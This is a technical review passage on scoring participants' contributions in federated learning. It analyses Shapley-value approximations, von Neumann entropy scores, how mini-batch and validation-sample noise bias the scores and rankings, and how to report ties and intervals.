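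In the example with ten participants, the tenth would form its own cluster, and the server would measure what its update adds to the others', regardless of whether it resembles them. If the step were long enough for the nine similar updates to achieve most of the possible improvement in their direction, the tenth participant would score higher than each of the nine.

The paper measured accuracy by rank correlation with Shapley values. For 16 participants on CIFAR-10, HGS-Shapley's correlation with the exact values was 0.985. In three larger federations, with 100 to 1,000 participants, its correlation with values estimated from 10,000 sampled joining orders was between 0.941 and 0.965. A cosine-based score reached only 0.185 to 0.355 in the three federations where the paper reports it.

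The strongest test of the rare-data claim used 100 simulated hospitals with chest X-rays. Only ten of the hospitals had X-rays showing a condition that appears in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. With HGS-Shapley, a randomly chosen hospital from these ten scored higher than a randomly chosen honest hospital from the rest about 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for GTG-Shapley. HGS-Shapley took 14 seconds, while the sampled values took more than five hours.

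When all participants had nearly identical data, the rank correlation fell to 0.45 because the clusters became arbitrary. This matters less for payment, since these participants should receive nearly identical scores, but it does matter if the server selects or excludes participants by rank. The paper recommends treating everyone equally in such cases.

The exact figures warrant caution. Two of the four authors work for FLock.io, which develops decentralised training and so has a commercial interest in such reward systems. The paper also prints the same rank correlation, average error and Hero-detection result for the cosine method on two different image collections, which looks like a copying error. For the full method on chest X-rays, it gives a rank correlation of 0.965 in one table and 0.958 in another.

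HGS-Shapley still divides each cluster's value among its members by their inner products with the validation gradient. With all 100 hospitals in one cluster, these inner products alone determined the order, and the rank correlation fell to 0.32. This shows that the method's accuracy comes mainly from measuring the loss between clusters. It isn't a clean test of the first-order Shapley value, because the method leaves out the participants' averaging weights when it divides a cluster's value. The method also needs a trusted validation set, so it can't help a group that uses agreement scores because it doesn't have one. *Rewarding the Heroes* suggests that artificial data might replace the validation set, but leaves the effect on the scores to future work.

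### Diversity within an update

Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, look for a score that needs neither validation data nor agreement with the group. They use the last layer of the network, which has one row of weights for each class that the model can predict. Let $M$ be the participant's change to this layer. The method computes the matrix $M M^{\top}$, divides it by the sum of its diagonal entries and finds its eigenvalues $p_1, \dots, p_C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the update's squared length is spread over independent directions. The score is their von Neumann entropy,

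$$-\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j \ln p_j .$$

The entropy is zero if the update lies in one direction, $\ln 2$ (0.69) if it spreads evenly over two, and $\ln 10$ (2.30) if it spreads evenly over ten. Towards the end of training, the last layer of a classifier tends to develop a nearly separate direction for each class, so a high entropy suggests that the participant has data on many classes.

In their software, Ukaye and colleagues divide the matrix by a different measure of its size. The effect on the entropy depends on the eigenvalues and so varies between participants, although they state that the change only rescales the entropy. The scores for two and ten even directions become 0.49 and 3.64, a ratio of 7.4 instead of 3.3. This matters for SpectralFed, one version of the method, because it smooths the entropies over rounds and uses them as averaging weights. The other version, SpectralFuse, combines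 the entropies with a class-wise cosine, which compares the participant's last layer with the group's separately for each class. SpectralFuse gives more weight to whichever signal ranks participants more consistently from round to round.

Ukaye and colleagues compared the scores with each participant's standalone accuracy, the accuracy of a model trained on its data alone. The table shows some of the correlations:

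| Images | How participants differ | Cosine | Class-wise cosine | Entropy | Entropy and class-wise cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classes only | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Amount of data only | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classes only | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Amount of data only | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Natural division | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
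| FedISIC (skin images) | Natural division | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Entropy was usually better than the plain cosine when participants had different classes. It was worse on CIFAR-10 when participants differed only in how much data they had, because a small dataset can cover as many classes as a large one. The class-wise cosine had the highest correlation on the two collections with natural divisions, so the results don't support giving up agreement scores altogether.

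Standalone accuracy is also a questionable standard for contribution. In the three-person project worth 100 points, C did badly alone but earned nearly the same Shapley value as A and B. A hospital that has data on only one rare disease would likewise do badly alone on a test that covers every disease.

Such a hospital would get a low entropy score too, because its update would concentrate on a few directions. Ukaye and colleagues suggest that entropy can credit minority classes and rare features that similarity scores undervalue. This is plausible for a participant that has rare classes in addition to common ones. But the formula uses only one participant's update at a time, so it measures how varied that participant's data are, not whether anyone else has the same data, and a participant with ten common classes will outrank the sole owner of a rare one.

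Entropy also doesn't distinguish useful variety from noise. In a large last layer, an update of random numbers spreads almost evenly over all directions and so gets nearly the highest possible score. The reported tests varied the classes and amounts of data but not the correctness of the labels, so they don't show how the method scores participants whose updates are varied because their data are wrong.

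## How mini-batch sampling distorts the scores

Participants rarely compute a gradient on all their data. They usually draw a small random sample, known as a mini-batch or simply a batch, and a different draw would have given a different gradient. The gradient that participant $i$ sends is therefore

$$\hat g_i = g_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient on all its data and $\varepsilon_i$ is the mini-batch noise. The noise is zero on average over many draws, but in a single round it can be several times as long as $g_i$. If the server scores updates with a validation gradient, the noise makes the scores less precise. If it scores them by their agreement with the group's update, the noise also raises them, most of all for the participants with the noisiest gradients.

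### The update and the data behind it

Suppose the inner product of a hospital's update with the validation gradient averages 4 over all the batches the hospital could draw, but is −1 for this round's batch. The score of −1 is correct for this update, since a small step along it would raise the validation loss. But it is 5 too low as an estimate of what the hospital's records usually contribute. The group has to decide whether to credit the update it received or the data behind it.

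In-Run Data Shapley assigns credit for the update that training actually made, because it scores the examples in the batch used for that update. Wang, Mittal and colleagues also fix other random choices, such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), so nothing in the utility is random. The version for Adam by Ding and colleagues works the same way. Wang, Mittal and colleagues contrast their method with Shapley values from retraining. Those values measure an example's average contribution over all the models that a random training procedure might produce, so they can't describe its contribution to one particular model.

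*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) describes a data market in which each hospital supplies 500 randomly chosen patient records per request, although it may hold a million. Each draw defines an ordinary game with its own Shapley values, so the paper treats a hospital's Shapley value as a random variable. Its mean measures the hospital's average contribution, and its variance measures how much that contribution changes from draw to draw.

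The simplest case is an additive utility, $u(S) = \sum_{k \in S} w_k X_k$, in which $X_k$ is random with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. Participant $i$ adds $w_i X_i$ to every coalition, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i] = w_i\, \mu_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\phi_i) = w_i^2\, \sigma_i^2 .$$

First-order scores with fixed weights have exactly this form, with $X_i = \eta\, \hat g_i \cdot h$. Jia and Pei use normally distributed $X_i$ in their example, but the two formulas hold for any distribution with finite variance.

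Averaging the scores from $k$ independent draws divides the variance by $k$. In Jia and Pei's test on wine-quality data with ten players, going from 10 draws to 200 reduced the variance of the average by 94 per cent, close to the expected 95 per cent. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes how researchers who trace a model's outputs to its training data similarly compute the scores several times with independent random choices and average them. Repeating a round is usually impractical for a federation, so it has to average over different rounds, which aren't exact repeats because the model changes in between.

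Noise in the validation gradient is always an error, but the randomness of the mini-batch is an error only if the group wants to value the members' data, for example to choose members for future rounds.

### Noise in the validation inner product

Let $\Sigma_i$ be the covariance matrix of participant $i$'s single-example gradients. Its entries describe how much each gradient entry varies across examples and how the gradient entries vary together. Its trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i)$, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the average squared distance between one example's gradient and $g_i$. If the participant draws a batch of $B$ examples independently, the noise has covariance $\Sigma_i / B$ and average squared length $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i)/B$, which we call the noise energy.

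A participant with a finite dataset usually draws its batch without repeating examples, which makes the noise smaller than if examples could repeat. For a batch of $B$ examples drawn from $D$, *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) gives a formula that multiplies the noise energy by $(D-B)/(D-1)$. This factor is about one half if a participant uses 300 of its 600 images, and zero if it uses all 600, so the noise disappears.

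The server estimates the validation gradient from a sample too. With $m$ validation examples, it obtains $\hat h = h + \xi$, where $\xi$ has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_h / m$. The inner product that it computes is

$$\hat g_i \cdot \hat h = g_i \cdot h + \varepsilon_i \cdot h + g_i \cdot \xi + \varepsilon_i \cdot \xi .$$

If the two samples are independent, each of the last three terms is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased. The three terms are also uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up:

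$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_i \cdot \hat h) = \frac{h^{\top} \Sigma_i\, h}{B} + \frac{g_i^{\top} \Sigma_h\, g_i}{m} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i \Sigma_h)}{B\,m} .$$

The first term comes from the participant's batch. Only noise along the validation gradient $h$ contributes, because noise perpendicular to $h$ doesn't change the inner product. The second term comes from the validation sample, and only noise along the participant's gradient contributes. The third term arises because the two noises can resemble each other by chance. A larger batch reduces the first and third terms but not the second, so a small validation sample limits the precision of the score no matter how much data the participant uses.

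The number of directions in which the gradients vary matters as much as the noise energy. Suppose that $g_i$ and $h$ both have length 1, so their true inner product is at most 1, and that each estimate has a noise energy of 10. If the noise spreads evenly over a million directions, the three terms are 10, 10 and 100, each divided by a million, and the score's standard deviation is 0.011. If the same noise is confined to 100 directions that include those of $g_i$ and $h$, the standard deviation is 1.1 and a single score is almost useless. In both cases, five sixths of the variance comes from the third term.

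Mini-batch noise lengthens both estimated gradients, which reduces the cosine between them on average even when the inner product is unbiased. Two hospitals with the same data can therefore have different cosines just because one uses smaller batches.

### A fixed validation sample

Each participant draws new batches every round, so the resulting sampling errors tend to cancel over a training run. But the server usually keeps the same validation examples throughout, so the errors from that sample don't cancel. If half of all patients smoke but 60 of the 100 in the validation sample do, hospitals with many smokers tend to score too high in every round. The size of this error changes as the model learns.

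If the batch causes an error with a standard deviation of 1 in each round, and the validation sample causes an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging over 100 rounds shrinks the batch error to 0.1. The validation error stays at 0.5 if it keeps the same sign and size from round to round. With a new validation sample each round, it would shrink to 0.05.

Rotating through portions of the same validation set saves computation, but greater precision requires more validation data. With a tenth of the examples in each round, the variance of the validation error is ten times as large, and averaging over ten rounds only brings it back to its original value. Smaller samples also increase the error caused by chance resemblance between the two noises.

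Jia and Pei found a similar limit when they reused data from the players. In one version of their method, each player supplies a pool of records once, and the method resamples from this pool instead of requesting new records. With new records, increasing the draws from 50 to 200 on the wine data reduced the variance of the average score by almost three quarters. With one pool of 250 records per player, the variance was slightly higher after 200 draws than after 50. More draws average out the randomness of resampling, but not the randomness in which records entered the pool.

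In reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts problems and training rewards correct answers, the gradient also depends on the model's random attempts. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) scores candidate training problems by the cosine between their gradients and the average gradient of at most 200 trusted validation problems. The model attempts all the validation problems again at the start of each round, which keeps the validation gradient up to date and averages out the randomness in the attempts. The gradient still depends on which problems were chosen for validation.

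Yang and colleagues describe using fewer attempts for each candidate problem than for each validation problem. This makes sense, because an error in the validation gradient affects every score, while an error in one candidate's gradient affects only its own. They report that scoring adds about 65 per cent to the computation. However, the settings they print use 16 attempts for both kinds of problem, which would add 52 per cent. Using 128 attempts per validation problem would add about 66 per cent.

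### The bias in group alignment

The inner product with a validation gradient is unbiased because the two samples are independent. Group alignment violates this condition, because the combined update $\hat g_N = \sum_j w_j\, \hat g_j$ contains participant $i$'s own update and therefore its noise:

$$\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_N = w_i \lVert \hat g_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\, \hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j .$$

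Participants draw their batches independently, so the noise in the terms with $j \neq i$ averages out to zero. It doesn't average out of the squared length:

$$\mathbb{E} \lVert \hat g_i \rVert^2 = \lVert g_i \rVert^2 + 2\, g_i \cdot \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i] + \mathbb{E} \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert^2 = \lVert g_i \rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i)}{B} .$$

Putting the two together gives

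$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_N] = g_i \cdot g_N + \frac{w_i \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i)}{B} .$$

The last term is the bias. The Shapley value of group alignment multiplies the inner product by $w_i$ once more, so its bias is $w_i^2 \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i)/B$.

Two papers derive parts of this result in other settings. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), on training image generators, proves that the squared length of a batch gradient is too large on average by the per-example gradient variance divided by the batch size. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) shows that, because participants' batches are independent, noise averages out of the inner products between different participants' gradients but remains in each gradient's squared length.

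The bias is never negative, so averaging over rounds doesn't remove it. The moving average that Xu and colleagues apply to their cosine scores keeps 95 per cent of the old value each round. This reduces independent random fluctuations to about 16 per cent of their original size but leaves a constant bias unchanged. Xu and colleagues recognise that mini-batch noise can make an honest participant's exact cosine gradient Shapley value negative in some rounds, and a moving average helps with such fluctuations.

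A participant's noise energy can be high because its batches are small, its records are varied or some of its labels are wrong. Garima and colleagues found most of the wrong labels in a collection of photographs by looking for long single-example gradients. Group alignment gives extra credit for such long gradients.

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this bias for single training examples. Some methods for fine-tuning a language model choose, at each step, the examples whose combined gradient best matches that of the whole candidate batch. Each candidate is part of that target, so it gets credit for its own noise, divided by the number of candidates. In batches of artificial gradients with a known amount of noise, these methods chose the noisiest examples.

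Ten participants with equal weights show how large the effect can be in a federation. They all have the same true gradient, with a squared length of 1. The noise energy is 10 for nine of them and 20 for the tenth. Their expected inner products with the combined update are

$$1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3 .$$

The noisiest participant scores 50 per cent higher than the others, although its data have the same true gradient.

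Dividing by the lengths doesn't fully correct this. The updates have expected squared lengths of 11 and 21. The combined update has an expected squared length of 1 + 0.01 × (9 × 10 + 20) = 2.1, because averaging cancels most of the noise. The cosines are therefore approximately

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{11 \times 2.1}} = 0.416 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3}{\sqrt{21 \times 2.1}} = 0.452 ,$$

and the noisiest participant still ranks first. The approximation is accurate if the noise spreads over many directions, since the lengths and inner products then vary little from draw to draw.

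If a server uses these cosines as averaging weights, the noisiest participant gets the most influence on the model. Weights inversely proportional to the noise energies would minimise the noise in the combined update, and would give that participant half the weight of each of the others.

The error depends on the size of the group, because $w_i$ multiplies the bias. With 99 participants that have a noise energy of 10 and one that has 20, the cosines would be about 0.32 and 0.25, and the noisiest participant would rank last. But a federation with thousands of members still has the problem if its server selects only ten per round, because the combined update then contains only those ten.

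### Correcting the bias

The table applies several remedies to the group of ten. The first two rows repeat the uncorrected scores.

| Score | Each of the nine | The noisiest |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product with the combined update | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine with the combined update | 0.416 | 0.452 |
| Inner product with the average of the others | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine with the average of the others | 0.202 | 0.150 |
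| Cosine after scaling all updates to the same length | 0.426 | 0.378 |
| Inner product with the self-term from half-batches | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine with batches twice as large | 0.492 | 0.484 |
| Cosine with batches ten times as large | 0.738 | 0.658 |

Comparing each participant with the average of the others removes the bias, because the reference no longer contains the participant's noise. The server can calculate this score from the existing overall average by computing $\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_N - w_i \lVert \hat g_i \rVert^2$ and dividing by $1 - w_i$. This requires only one additional number per participant, the squared length of its update.

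However, this removes the real part of the self-term along with the noise. In the earlier example, where only one of ten participants had a rare kind of data, that participant's whole score of 0.01 was a real self-term, so it would fall to zero. The effect is larger for participants with a high weight. A hospital that holds 60 per cent of the records would be scored only on how well its gradient agrees with those from the other 40 per cent, even though most of the patients the model is meant to serve are its own.

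Chen, Luo and colleagues tested this correction on single examples. Their method, LOOM, compares each candidate with the average gradient of the other candidates and trains on half of each batch of 128. It averaged 56.5 per cent accuracy across four tests with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 54.2 per cent for training on the whole batch and between 53.4 and 54.2 per cent for the four methods that match the whole batch's gradient. When the researchers added wrong labels, mislabelled examples were less than a fifth as common among LOOM's selections as in the data. LOOM increased the time per training step by about 5 per cent. These results support the diagnosis, although a selection method that doesn't match gradients did almost as well, with 56.0 per cent accuracy.

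Scaling every update to the same length before averaging, as Xu and colleagues do, also ranks the noisiest participant last. The self-term remains, but with equal weights it is the same for everyone, about 0.24 of each cosine in the table. If the tenth participant sent random numbers, its cosine would still be about 0.25, compared with 0.42 for the others. Random numbers would score zero on average if they were compared with the average of only the other participants' updates. In Xu and colleagues' method, the weights also depend on earlier scores, so a participant that has scored well gets a larger self-term in the next round.

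A further option keeps the real self-term and removes only the noise. Each participant splits its batch into two independent halves and sends both gradients, $\hat g_i'$ and $\hat g_i''$. Their noises are independent, so $\hat g_i' \cdot \hat g_i''$ is an unbiased estimate of $\lVert g_i \rVert^2$. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning patterns that hold in several environments, uses the same device to estimate a squared gradient length from two random batches. The server puts this product in the self-term and uses the average of the two halves everywhere else:

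$$w_i\, \hat g_i' \cdot \hat g_i'' + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\, \hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j .$$

For a single gradient, splitting the batch adds hardly any computation but doubles the participant's upload, which is a serious problem for mobile phones. The participant could compute $\hat g_i' \cdot \hat g_i''$ itself and send only the result, but it could then inflate its own score. If it takes many local steps, it also has to train two copies of the model on separate samples to get two independent pseudo-gradients.

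Larger batches are the simplest remedy and require no additional communication. In the example, doubling every batch is just enough to correct the order of the cosines. Inner products improve more slowly. With batches ten times as large, they are 1.1 and 1.2, so the noisiest participant still has the highest score even though every participant does ten times as much computation. The amount of data each participant has also limits how large its batches can be.

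After correction, the noisiest participant in the table ranks level with the others by inner product but last by cosine. If the purpose is to value its data, the inner product is the right score, because the same true gradient lowers the loss by the same amount to first order. Ranking by cosine would penalise the participant for noise that may only reflect a small batch on a slow computer.

If the purpose is to value its typical update, there is a reason to rank it lower. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculate the expected loss after a noisy step to second order. In a federation with fixed weights, their result implies that participant $i$'s noise raises the expected loss by

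$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, w_i^2\, \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H \Sigma_i)}{B} ,$$

where $H$ is the curvature matrix of the loss. If the loss curves upwards in the noisy directions, a noisier update is therefore worth slightly less on average, and the difference grows with the square of the step. Neither purpose justifies ranking the noisiest participant first.

### The gradient noise scale

Whether these corrections matter in practice depends on the size of the noise relative to the true gradient. McCandlish and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2018, the gradient noise scale:

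$$\mathcal{B}_i = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i)}{\lVert g_i \rVert^2} .$$

It is a number of examples, or of tokens for a language model. Dividing it by the batch size gives the noise energy as a multiple of the true gradient's squared length. In the group of ten, the noise scale is 10 times the batch size for nine participants and 20 times for the last. In a group-alignment score, noise turns the self-term from $w_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2$ into

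$$w_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2 \left( 1 + \frac{\mathcal{B}_i}{B} \right) ,$$

so if the batch size equals the noise scale, the self-term is twice what it should be.

The noise scale also predicts the cosine between the gradients of two independent batches from the same data. This cosine is about $1/(1 + \mathcal{B}_i/B)$, which is 0.5 when the batch size equals the noise scale. *LESSER* (2026), a paper on selecting data for fine-tuning language models, reports a median cosine of 0.81 between two random batches of 128 examples, across 20 combinations of model and task. This corresponds to a noise scale of about 30 examples. The measurements come from the start of fine-tuning, when the gradients of typical examples share a common direction, so noise is a minor problem for scores at that stage.

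One way to measure the noise scale is to compare the gradients of small and large batches. Suppose the gradient's squared length averages 11 for batches of 100 examples and 2 for batches of 1,000. The true gradient contributes the same amount to both averages, so the difference of 9 comes from noise. Solving $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\,(1/100 - 1/1000) = 9$ gives $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) = 1000$. Noise therefore contributes 10 to the small-batch average, which leaves 1 for the true gradient's squared length. Dividing $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ by that squared length gives a noise scale of 1,000 examples.

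When many processors train a model on random parts of the same data, measuring gradient noise takes almost no extra computation, because each processor's gradient comes from a small batch and their average from a large one. A federated server can't use this method directly, because its participants may hold different kinds of data. If one hospital treats children and another treats adults, their gradients differ even without any noise, and the calculation would count this difference as noise. The server needs several independent gradients from the same participant, such as those from half-batches.

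Estimating the true gradient's length reliably takes many batches. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the noise scale of the OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, by comparing single documents with batches of 64. Some of their individual estimates of the true gradient's squared length were negative, although a squared length can't be, so they averaged over 4,096 batches. A federated server could try to correct the cosine for noise by dividing by estimates of the true lengths, but with estimates from only one round, it might have to take the square root of a negative number.

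### Measurements for large models

Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, recorded the noise scale during 433 training runs with models of up to a billion parameters:

| Type of model | Highest noise scales, roughly |
|---|---|
| Language models | 1 million tokens |
| Image classifiers | Tens of thousands of images |
| Diffusion models, which generate images | Hundreds of images |

The noise scale rose as the loss fell. At the same loss, it was about the same for small and large models, so larger models have noisier gradients mainly because they reach a lower loss. In one language model, the noise scale also changed nearly tenfold when the learning rate increased by factors of 8 and 16. A server therefore can't measure a participant's noise scale once and use it for the whole run.

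Companies train the largest language models with batches well above a million tokens. According to *LIBRA* (2026), the batch size rose from 4 million to 16 million tokens during the training of Llama 3, and from 16 million to 128 million for MiniMax-01. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) lists a maximum batch size of 94.4 million tokens for another recent model. If the noise scale is a million tokens, the noise energy in the gradient of a 16-million-token batch is only 6 per cent of the true gradient's squared length.

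Scores for individual participants don't benefit from this. If 100 participants share the 16 million tokens equally, each computes its gradient on 160,000, and its noise energy is 6.25 times the true gradient's squared length. The combined update is accurate enough to train the model well, but each participant's update is mostly noise. In a group-alignment score, this noise would make the self-term more than seven times its true value.

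The noise scale for language models is still uncertain. Merrill and colleagues compared their measurements of it with the largest batch size that trained the OLMo models as well as smaller batches did. That batch size levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, which puts it well below the million tokens in Aach and colleagues' runs. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the noise scale isn't a reliable guide to the best batch size. Using it for scores doesn't require the assumptions about the optimiser and the curvature of the loss that choosing a batch size does, because the ratio of noise energy to squared length follows directly from the definition.

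Later rounds are likely to give noisier scores. The true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum of its loss, and the noise may grow. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) found that the variance of batch gradients increased with distance from the initial parameters in three OLMo2 models with 100 million to a billion parameters. That distance came from moving the parameters in random directions instead of training the models, so the result is only indirect evidence about real training runs.

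Long local training averages out some of the sampling noise. If a participant takes ten short steps, each on a new batch, its pseudo-gradient is about as precise as a gradient from a batch ten times as large. But the participant also drifts towards the minimum of its own loss. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) compared each participant's update with its own gradient at the shared parameters, using the CIFAR-10 photographs. When each participant had different classes, the median cosine between them fell from 0.66 in round 1 to 0.38 in round 60. With uneven mixtures of classes, it fell from 0.85 to 0.28. These cosines combine the effects of noise, drift and the participants' use of momentum, so they don't show how much using larger batches would help.

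## From noisy scores to a ranking of participants

Mini-batch noise can dominate a participant's score in a single round. But a server that selects or excludes participants needs only their order, which may stay the same despite errors in the scores. One way to test this is to repeat the whole procedure with the same participants, data and method, changing only the random choices, such as the batches and the model's initial parameters. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) identifies the randomness of training and the randomness of the algorithms that approximate the Shapley value as two sources of uncertainty in the scores. Geimer and colleagues compared scores across rules for combining updates, which tests the effect of changing the method rather than the effect of chance.

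### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation compares each participant's positions in two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between participant $i$'s two positions and there are no ties, it equals

$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of participant pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The top-$k$ overlap is the share of the best $k$ participants in one ranking who are also among the best $k$ in the other. It averages $k/n$ by chance, so an overlap of 50 per cent is no better than chance if the server picks five participants out of ten.

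Suppose one run ranks five participants A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.8. Kendall's is 0.6, because eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two swap. A server that selects the top two participants picks A and B both times, but a server that excludes the lowest-ranked one drops E after the first run and D after the second. The relevant measure is therefore overlap at the top of the ranking for selection and at the bottom for exclusion.

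Payment depends on more than the order. If four participants receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the payment after one run and 70, 15, 10 and 5 per cent after another, both rank correlations are 1, although the first participant's pay has almost doubled. The group should therefore check how much each share varies between runs. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) likewise uses a different measure for each purpose: total value for payment, rank for crediting the top contributors, and whether a score passes a filter for removing the lowest ones.

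### The chance of a wrong order

Let $D_t$ be participant $i$'s score minus participant $j$'s in round $t$. Suppose that $D_t$ has a normal distribution with mean $\delta > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the rounds are independent. The average of $D_t$ over $T$ rounds then has mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The server puts the two in the wrong order if this average is negative, which happens with probability

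$$\Phi\!\left( -\frac{\delta \sqrt{T}}{\sigma} \right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in the difference between two scores. If the two scores have unrelated errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, $\sigma$ is 1.41. An error that raises both scores equally does not change $\sigma$.

If the gap $\delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong order is 46 per cent after one round, 16 per cent after 100 rounds and 2.3 per cent after 400. Reducing it to 5 per cent takes 271 rounds, and halving the gap quadruples that number. The single-round figure assumes a normal distribution, but the figures for many rounds depend much less on that assumption because averages of many independent values are usually close to normal.

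A ranking of ten participants contains 45 pairs. Suppose that their true scores are evenly spaced, a tenth of $\sigma$ apart, and that $\sigma$ is the same for every pair. Adding up the chances for all pairs gives the expected number in the wrong order:

| Rounds | Chance of a wrong order for two neighbours | Expected pairs in the wrong order, out of 45 | Expected Kendall correlation with the true order |
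|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 16.2 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 16% | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 0.2 | 0.99 |

After 100 rounds, most of the ranking is right, but at least one pair of neighbours is probably in the wrong order. Errors are more common in larger groups if more participants fall within the same range of scores. With 100 evenly spaced participants in that range, neighbours would still be in the wrong order 43 per cent of the time after 400 rounds. The order of two participants with equal true scores is always arbitrary.

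These errors matter only when they change the server's decision. If the server selects five participants, swapping the first and second has no effect, but close scores for the fifth and sixth make the selection unreliable even when the correlation for the whole ranking is high.

Two noisy runs usually agree with each other less than either agrees with the true ranking. If each run has a 16 per cent chance of putting a pair of participants in the wrong order, the two runs disagree about that pair 27 per cent of the time. A ranking can therefore be fairly good even when the correlation between runs is only moderate, provided the runs' errors are independent.

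### When more rounds don't help

Errors that persist from round to round break this condition. Suppose participant $i$'s true advantage over participant $j$ is $0.1\sigma$, but an unrepresentative validation sample biases the difference by $0.15\sigma$ towards $j$ in every round. The average difference then converges to $-0.05\sigma$, and the chance of a wrong order rises from 52 per cent after one round to 69 per cent after 100 and 84 per cent after 400. With more rounds, repeated runs on the same validation sample will more consistently give the same wrong order. The self-term bias in group-alignment scores has the same effect when one participant's gradients are noisier than another's.

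*Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) added noise to the validation set used to score single training examples. The number of examples with positive Shapley values fell by much more than the number that changed from negative to positive, so the noise shifted the values downward instead of only scattering them.

Errors can also last for several rounds, for instance when a participant keeps reusing the same few batches. If the correlation between errors in consecutive rounds is 0.5 and halves with each additional round of separation, averaging over 400 rounds reduces the error only as much as averaging over 133 independent ones. The chance of a wrong order in the earlier example then rises from 2.3 to 12 per cent. With a correlation of 0.9, the 400 rounds are equivalent to 21 independent ones, and the chance is 32 per cent.

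Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Value Estimation on Private Gradients*, observe that marginal contributions shrink in later rounds of federated training. If the noise doesn't shrink too, later rounds can make a good ranking worse. Suppose the gap between two participants is $0.2\sigma$ in each of the first 100 rounds and zero afterwards. The chance of ranking them in the wrong order is 2.3 per cent after 100 rounds but 16 per cent after 400, because the last 300 rounds add only noise.

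The gap can also change sign. If participant $i$ leads participant $j$ by $0.3\sigma$ per round for 100 rounds and then trails by $0.1\sigma$ per round for 300, their totals are equal. A tie may be right for dividing credit for the whole run, but it is misleading for choosing participants for the next round, because $j$ is now the more useful of the two.

### Intervals and ties

A server can show this uncertainty by publishing an interval for the difference between each pair of participants. It calculates the average difference $\bar D$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the differences across rounds. A 95 per cent interval for one pair is then

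$$\bar D \pm 1.96\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{T}} .$$

Separate intervals for each participant's score are less useful than an interval for the difference between two scores, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear, especially if both scores share errors. To keep the chance of any false distinction in the ranking below 5 per cent, the server must widen the intervals for the differences. Dividing the 5 per cent equally among the pairs raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.64 for four participants and 3.26 for ten.

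In the following example, $s$ is 0.57 for every pair and there are 100 rounds, so the server treats two participants as tied unless their average scores differ by more than 2.64 × 0.057 = 0.15.

| Participant | Average score | Clearly better participants | Clearly worse participants | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | None | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | 0.42 | None | D | 1–3 |
| C | 0.30 | A | D | 2–3 |
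| D | 0.05 | A, B, C | None | 4 |

A ties with B and B ties with C, but A is clearly better than C. The server therefore can't sort the participants into separate groups of equals without ignoring some of the evidence. Giving each participant a range of possible ranks keeps all of it. To select two participants, the server should take A and then either alternate between B and C or pick one of them at random. If it has to exclude one participant, there is good evidence for excluding D.

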